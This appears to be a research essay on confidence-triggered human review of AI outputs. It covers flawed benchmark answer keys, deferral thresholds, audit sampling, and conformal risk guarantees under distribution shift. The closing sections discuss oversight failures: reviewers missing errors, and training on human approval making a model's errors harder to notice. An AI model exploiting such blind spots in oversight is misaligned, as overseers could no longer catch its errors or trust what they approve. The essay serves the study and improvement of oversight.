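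OpenAI audited two sets of programming tasks in which hidden tests serve as the answer key. For SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

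OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

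| Test | What singled out the suspect items | Who judged them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review | People, in a planned follow-up review | 147 of 350 corrected or removed |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repeated failure by one model | Engineers | About 82 of 138 flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | Automated filter that included failed attempts | Agents with a researcher, and engineers separately | 200 or 249 of 286 broken |

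None of these accounts mentions a model's stated confidence as a reason for reviewing the benchmark. Repeated failure prompted the review of SWE-bench Verified and helped prompt the review of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch's notices don't explain how the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath worked, so it isn't evidence that a model's disagreement with the answer key exposed the errors. All three reviews involved human judgement.

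Repeated failure is a cruder signal than confident disagreement, because a model also fails repeatedly at problems that are too hard for it. The engineers found no serious flaw in about 40% of the SWE-bench Verified problems they audited. For questions with short answers, a tester could check whether the model gives the same answer each time, and whether that answer differs from the answer key. That would be a stronger reason to suspect the key, although a model can also repeat a mistake.

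A model's failures also can't reveal a test that is too lenient. Engineers chose low test coverage, which can let an incomplete program pass, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the real share could be higher.

A test's flaws can also be harder to find with a model that saw the test in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the instructions never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. If a model has learned the mistakes in a test's answer key, its answers will match them, so it can't be used to find them.

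### What a wrong key does to confidence measurements

As with Humanity's Last Exam, an answer key that marks right answers wrong makes a model look overconfident. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing blog post that cites Epoch's newsletter, reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed similar. It gives GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems as about 35% before and 72.5% after, though the two figures come from different reports. A model with those scores that stated 75% confidence on every problem would have seemed about 40 points overconfident under the old key and 2.5 points overconfident under the new one.

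Wrong keys also lower the measured AUROC. Suppose a share $m$ of the answers marked wrong are really right, and a share $n$ of those marked right are really wrong. If the mismarked answers have the same spread of confidence as other answers that are truly right or truly wrong, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - m - n)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

If the true AUROC is 0.80, $m = 0.3$ and $n = 0$, the measured AUROC is 0.71. Harder levels probably have more wrong labels, so the measured AUROC could fall with difficulty even if the model's confidence remained equally informative.

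The correction matters for Kaddour and colleagues' results from coding agents on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the full set are broken. At that rate, up to 30 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 apparent failures could be good patches that faulty tests rejected. If all 30 were, the agent's overconfidence, measured after it finished the work, would be 8 points instead of 38, and its AUROC would rise from 0.58 to about 0.65 by the formula above. Faulty tests could explain most of the agent's apparent overconfidence, but even then its confidence would be a weak guide to which patches need review.

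## Setting a review rule and checking that it works

An overseer with a confidence signal and some reliably marked answers still has to decide which outputs experts will read, then find out whether the reading helps. Review removes an error only if the signal flags it and a reviewer notices it, so

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flagged errors that reviewers catch}.$$

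### The same threshold on familiar and harder tasks

Suppose an overseer chooses a confidence threshold on familiar tasks and keeps it when harder ones arrive. The numbers below are invented.

| | 1,000 familiar outputs | 1,000 harder outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 500 |
| Errors flagged | 70 | 200 |
| Correct answers flagged | 130 | 100 |
| Share of flagged errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 50% |
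| Errors removed | 63 (63%) | 100 (20%) |
| Errors removed per 100 reviews | 32 | 33 |
| Errors left | 37 | 400 |

The number of errors left has risen from 37 to 400, but the reviewers can't tell from their own results, because they still remove about as many errors per 100 reviews as before.

The formula also shows where extra effort would help. On the harder tasks, review would remove 40% of all errors if reviewers caught every flagged error, and 50% if the signal flagged every error. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% would bring the share removed to 32%, as would flagging 320 errors instead of 200.

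### Choosing a budget and thresholds

When a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, an output is worth reviewing if its chance of error is above 10%, assuming reviewers catch every error they read. If they catch only a share $k$, the cut-off rises to $1/(10k)$, which is 11% if they catch 90% of errors and 20% if they catch half. The 700 unflagged outputs on the harder tasks contain 300 errors, or 43%. Reading all of them would be worthwhile even if reviewers caught only 30% of the errors, so the number of available experts limits how many can be reviewed.

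Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that an overseer with a limited number of reviews does best by choosing the outputs with the largest expected saving. Each further review then saves no more than the one before. This is a reason to set a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. Once the flagged outputs have been reviewed, 100 more reviews would remove about three errors from the familiar tasks, but 13 from the harder tasks if reviewers notice 30% of the errors there. The overseer should move reviews to the harder tasks until another review would save about the same at either level.

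Some errors also do more harm than others. Yu and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Their main scenario counts a missed warm day as equal to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equal to three. If reviewers make no mistakes, a prediction of "safe" needs review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, while a prediction of "too warm" needs review only when that chance is above 33%.

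In that study, an estimator that combined six kinds of signal ranked errors better than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869, but its total cost was higher. It sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and its total cost, measured in reviews, was 0.57 per day instead of 0.42. The 1% threshold depends on getting very small probabilities right, and the researchers had only 1,195 examples to fit them.

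Review can also make decisions worse. If reviewers replace the model's answer with their own, accuracy improves only when they are right more often than the model is on the flagged outputs. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time to break even, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered accuracy. In the example above, the model is right on 65% of the flagged familiar outputs and 33% of the flagged harder ones. Reviewers therefore need to exceed a lower accuracy on the harder tasks, but they are also less accurate on those tasks.

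### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

Experts who read only flagged outputs can't tell the overseer about errors in the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation, in which feedback from busy experts arrives late and covers only some cases. The remedy is to reserve part of the review budget for an audit sample drawn at random from the unflagged outputs.

The audit has its own blind spot. On the harder tasks, 43% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, but auditors who notice 30% of those errors would report an error rate of 13%. If auditors notice a share $s$ of errors and wrongly reject a share $f$ of correct answers, the true error rate is

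$$p = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $f = 0$, a reported 13% becomes 43%.

To estimate $s$ and $f$, the overseer can mix in outputs already known to be right or wrong, without telling the auditors. For $s$, it is best to use the model's own confident errors that a later test or outcome exposed, because errors invented for the purpose may be easier to spot.

Suppose auditors read 100 unflagged outputs and report 13 errors. The 95% interval for the reported rate is about 8% to 21%, which doesn't contain the true value. Dividing by 0.3 gives an interval of 26% to 70%, and any uncertainty about the 0.3 widens it further.

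Catch rates also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) notes that fatigue and cognitive biases affect experts' reliability, and uses each expert's recent results to decide when to send them a case. On tasks without an answer key, the known outputs mixed into the audit may be the only record of reviewers' recent results.

An audit can also act as an alarm. Suppose auditors read 50 unflagged outputs a week. On the familiar tasks, where about 4% of these outputs are wrong and auditors notice 90% of the errors, they would report fewer than two errors a week on average. On the harder tasks, they would report about six. An alarm set to sound at five or more reported errors would sound in 3% of weeks with familiar tasks and 79% of weeks with harder ones. But if auditors noticed only 8% of the errors on the harder tasks, they would report as few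 as before, and the overseer would conclude that nothing had changed.

### Deferral when the inputs change

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a confidence ranking with an ideal ranking that puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a model's accuracy is $A$ and it accepts a share $c$ of its answers, the best possible accuracy among the accepted answers is 1 when $c \le A$ and $A/c$ otherwise.

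In the worked example, the rule accepts 80% of the familiar outputs unread, and 96% of those are right. A perfect rule accepting the same share would get 100% right, and accepting at random would get 90%. On the harder tasks, the rule accepts 70% of outputs, and 57% of those are right, compared with 71% for a perfect rule and 50% for random acceptance. Using confidence therefore gives about five eighths of the possible gain over random acceptance on familiar tasks and a third on harder ones.

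Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between actual and ideal performance to the inherent unpredictability of some answers, the model's limited ability, confidence scores that rank answers in the wrong order, noise from small samples, and distribution shift. Rescaling the confidence scores does little to close the gap because it rarely changes their order.

The loss from shift can be large. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite images, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. As the corruption increased, the gain in accuracy from setting aside the least confident 10% of answers fell towards zero, and it became slightly negative for a few models. They conclude that deferral can't recover errors that a model makes confidently.

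Part of that fall follows from the lower starting accuracy. Setting aside 10% of the answers, all of them wrong, raises accuracy from 84% on the full set to 93% on the rest, a gain of 9 points. When accuracy starts at 15%, setting aside the same share of wrong answers raises it by less than 2 points.

The study's second measure, which allows a fairer comparison, averages the gap from the ideal ranking over every possible share of accepted answers. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. A random order would score $-A\ln A$, where $A$ is accuracy, which gives 0.146 for clean images (84% accuracy) and 0.285 for the heaviest cloud (15%). The measured gap was therefore about a quarter of the random gap on clean images and about 70% of it under cloud. These shares are rough because they use accuracy averaged over models and datasets. The ranking became much worse,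 but on average it was still better than chance.

The size of the loss may not carry over to language models, because heavy cloud destroys the information in an image, whereas a hard proof contains everything needed to judge it. Training a system to decide when to defer doesn't avoid the problem either. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested such systems on corrupted images. One sometimes deferred *less* often when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring, and another did poorly at every deferral rate on noisy images.

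### What risk guarantees promise

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers, rather than a single one, that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method relies on a mathematical guarantee rather than trust in the model's confidence scores.

For a multiple-choice test, a tester might take 99 questions with known answers and score each one by how little probability the model gave to the right option. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new question, the tester scores every option the same way and puts those at or below the cut-off in the set. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set therefore has a 90% chance of including the right option, however poor the model's confidence is.

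This guarantee holds only on average. Sets that contain the right answer for 97% of 800 familiar questions and 62% of 200 hard ones meet a 90% target overall. The average also includes all questions, while an overseer cares about the ones nobody reviews. Suppose the rule accepts an answer without review when its set contains only one option, which happens for 400 of 1,000 questions. A 90% target allows the sets to miss the right answer 100 times, and if all of those misses fall among the 400, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

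Learn-then-Test, a related method, directly limits the error rate among accepted answers. The tester tries thresholds on marked answers from strict to lenient, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed. For a 10% limit with 90% confidence, a threshold that accepts 100 marked answers passes if at most five are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, five or fewer errors would occur only 6% of the time. Six or fewer would occur 12% of the time, which is more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows.

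A guarantee can't make confidence more informative. If confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the rule can meet a strict error limit only by accepting very few answers. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) derives a lower bound on the share of answers a model must withhold. In its example, a model with a weak confidence signal must withhold at least 67% of its answers to meet a 2% limit on errors. The bound makes sense only when right and wrong answers are about equally likely beforehand, since a model that is right 99% of the time could meet the limit by answering everything. Hard tasks are closer to the equal-odds case.

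All of these guarantees assume that the new tasks resemble the marked ones. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the marked and new tasks together wouldn't change the probabilities. Even changing a technical setting can break it. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, with a 90% target. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. With the same questions and trained models, changing only the numerical precision or the temperature lowered the average to 63.9%, with a worst case of 50.8%.

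### Relaxing the assumption

Giving more weight to marked questions that resemble the new ones relaxes the assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meaning of the prompts, and on MMLU its sets met their target more reliably than the standard method's when the subject changed. But similarly worded questions can differ in difficulty. An open conjecture in number theory can read much like a textbook exercise, and if nobody has marked a comparable problem, there is nothing suitable to weight.

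A more cautious approach is to plan for the worst known case. Doula and Mühlhäuser calculate a cut-off for each combination of settings and use the largest. The guarantee then holds for all of them, but the prediction sets can be larger. An overseer could do the same with levels of difficulty, but only levels where somebody can mark the answers.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several of these ideas on language models that choose from a list of options. They used Learn-then-Test to set thresholds on familiar data and two practice shifts, then applied those thresholds to nine other shifted sets. With three training runs for each set, there were 27 tests per model. The table shows how many of these tests exceeded a 10% error limit.

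| Rule | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, tested threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets with one option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Trained risk score, tested threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The trained score helped, although it ranked errors hardly any better than the plain probability did. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single probability threshold doesn't carry over between tasks with different numbers of options.

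No threshold worked for some shifts. On banking requests with 77 categories and financial tweets with 20, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30–60% of the time. With a 5% limit, thresholds set on familiar data alone led the models to answer almost none of the shifted questions, so they met the limit but were not useful. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that nobody has seen.

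### Other reasons to send an output to an expert

An overseer can add triggers for review besides low confidence. In the worked example, 43% of the unflagged outputs on the harder tasks are wrong, so an extra trigger there finds errors better than random selection only if more than 43% of the outputs it adds are wrong. The table compares some invented cases.

| Extra trigger | Unflagged outputs it adds | Errors among them |
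|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 43 (43%) |
| Alarm that the tasks have changed | 700 | 300 (43%) |
| Second model with different weaknesses | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Second model with similar weaknesses | 125 | 45 (36%) |
| No formal proof, when half the correct answers have one | 500 | 300 (60%) |

A shift alarm can detect that the old threshold no longer applies, but it can't identify which outputs are wrong. When Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten other stations, their detector flagged every case as too unlike the training data and sent them all to review. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

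A warning system can detect harmless changes and still miss harmful ones. In the SHIFT-JEV tests, a detector that tracked how often the model chose each answer caught 95–99% of changes in how common each answer was, but Saeed and colleagues report that those changes did not lower accuracy. When they removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their full system withheld only about 40% of the answers. Distance from familiar inputs was little or no better than chance at identifying errors, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

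A separate verifier can be a worse guide than a random choice if it shares the first model's weaknesses, as other models often do. The fourth row of the table is an example. Saeed and colleagues cite Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that fast decision models and the language models used as judges tend to make mistakes on the same items.

Formal checks, by contrast, confirm right answers. If half of the 400 correct unflagged answers had a computer-checked proof, experts could concentrate on the other 500 outputs, of which 60% are wrong. Someone would still have to confirm that the 200 formal statements express the intended claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives mathematical proofs as an example of "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, but many research judgements have no such check.

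Reviewing smaller steps is meant to help reviewers catch a larger share of errors. Experts may miss an error in a 40-page argument but notice it when they examine one lemma at a time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts that this helps whenever each part is easier to judge than the whole, but points out that some parts still need judgements on which experts disagree, and that someone has to combine the verdicts. Suppose a conclusion fails only if ten supporting studies are all wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance of failure is one in ten billion. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of failure is at least 5%, and a reviewer who reads one study at a time may never question that assumption.

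### When to reset or abandon the rule

A new kind of task, model version, prompt, temperature or team of reviewers can invalidate the review rule. After any of these changes, the overseer should check the rule again by comparing error rates in flagged and unflagged outputs at each level of difficulty, with both rates corrected for errors that reviewers miss.

Without that correction, a useless signal can look informative. In the worked example, reviewers find errors in 33% of the flagged outputs and auditors find them in 13% of the unflagged ones. If the flags were random and half of the outputs in each group were wrong, the same catch rates of 50% and 30% would still lead reviewers to find errors in 25% of the flagged outputs and auditors in 15% of the unflagged ones, only because the errors in the flagged outputs were easier to notice.

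If flagged outputs are wrong more often than unflagged ones, the ranking is worth keeping, and the overseer can use new marked answers to reset the threshold. If there is no difference, confidence no longer helps the overseer choose what to review. The overseer should then choose by how serious a mistake would be, or at random, until another signal is shown to predict errors.

A low catch rate on known errors is a more serious problem, because choosing different outputs to review can't fix it. If reviewers miss most errors, their approval is weak evidence that an output is right. The overseer then has to find a better way of checking or stop relying on the model for those tasks.

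### Whether the rule can scale

Confidence-triggered review saves expert time wherever the confidence ranking is better than chance. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses random routing as a baseline, and the worked example can be compared with the same baseline. On familiar tasks, if experts caught 90% of the errors they read, they would need 700 random reviews to remove the 63 errors that the rule removes with 200. On the harder tasks, if they caught half of the errors the rule flags and 30% of the others, they would need about 526 random reviews to match the rule's 300. The saving in reviews falls from 71% to 43%, which is still large.

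Reading all 1,000 harder outputs would remove only 190 of the 500 errors, and following the rule removes 100 with 30% of the work. This is a strong argument for the rule when an overseer has to use the outputs anyway and can't hire more experts.

The same figures also support the opposing argument. Even if experts read every output, 310 errors would remain in work they had approved. Part of the rule's saving also comes from selecting errors that reviewers notice more easily. Joint misses stay in the accepted work, and on the hardest tasks they may make up most of the total. A falling cost per error removed does not show how many of them remain.

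*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect this to get worse. It considers using AI agents to research whether their successors are safe, and assumes that the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Many of the judgements involved have no clear criteria, and people make systematic mistakes about them. Training on human approval can then make a model's errors harder to notice, as Wen and colleagues found. Models may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them.

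The paper considers two remedies. The first is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the ability generalises. But people can measure whether it has generalised to a task only if they can judge performance on that task. The second is to improve oversight by breaking the work into parts, which raises the same problems of judgement and shared assumptions. Confidence-triggered review relies partly on both generalisation and oversight, because confidence measured on checkable tasks has to stay informative on the others, and experts have to recognise the errors in the answers they are sent.

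The paper argues that these difficulties are likely, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. Its argument is strongest for safety research, where a single mistaken approval could be catastrophic. In most fields, later work exposes many of the errors that reviewers miss, so an overseer can tolerate some and use them to recalibrate the rule.

The paper suggests studying the problem on tasks that specialists can judge and non-specialists can't. An overseer could have non-specialists run the whole rule, including the audit, and then ask specialists to count the errors that got through. This would measure both factors in the formula with reviewers who lack the expertise to judge the answers. It would also show whether the audit correction works when the auditors are no better than the reviewers. We still wouldn't know whether a student checking a specialist's proof fails in the same way as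 a specialist checking a proof that nobody yet understands.
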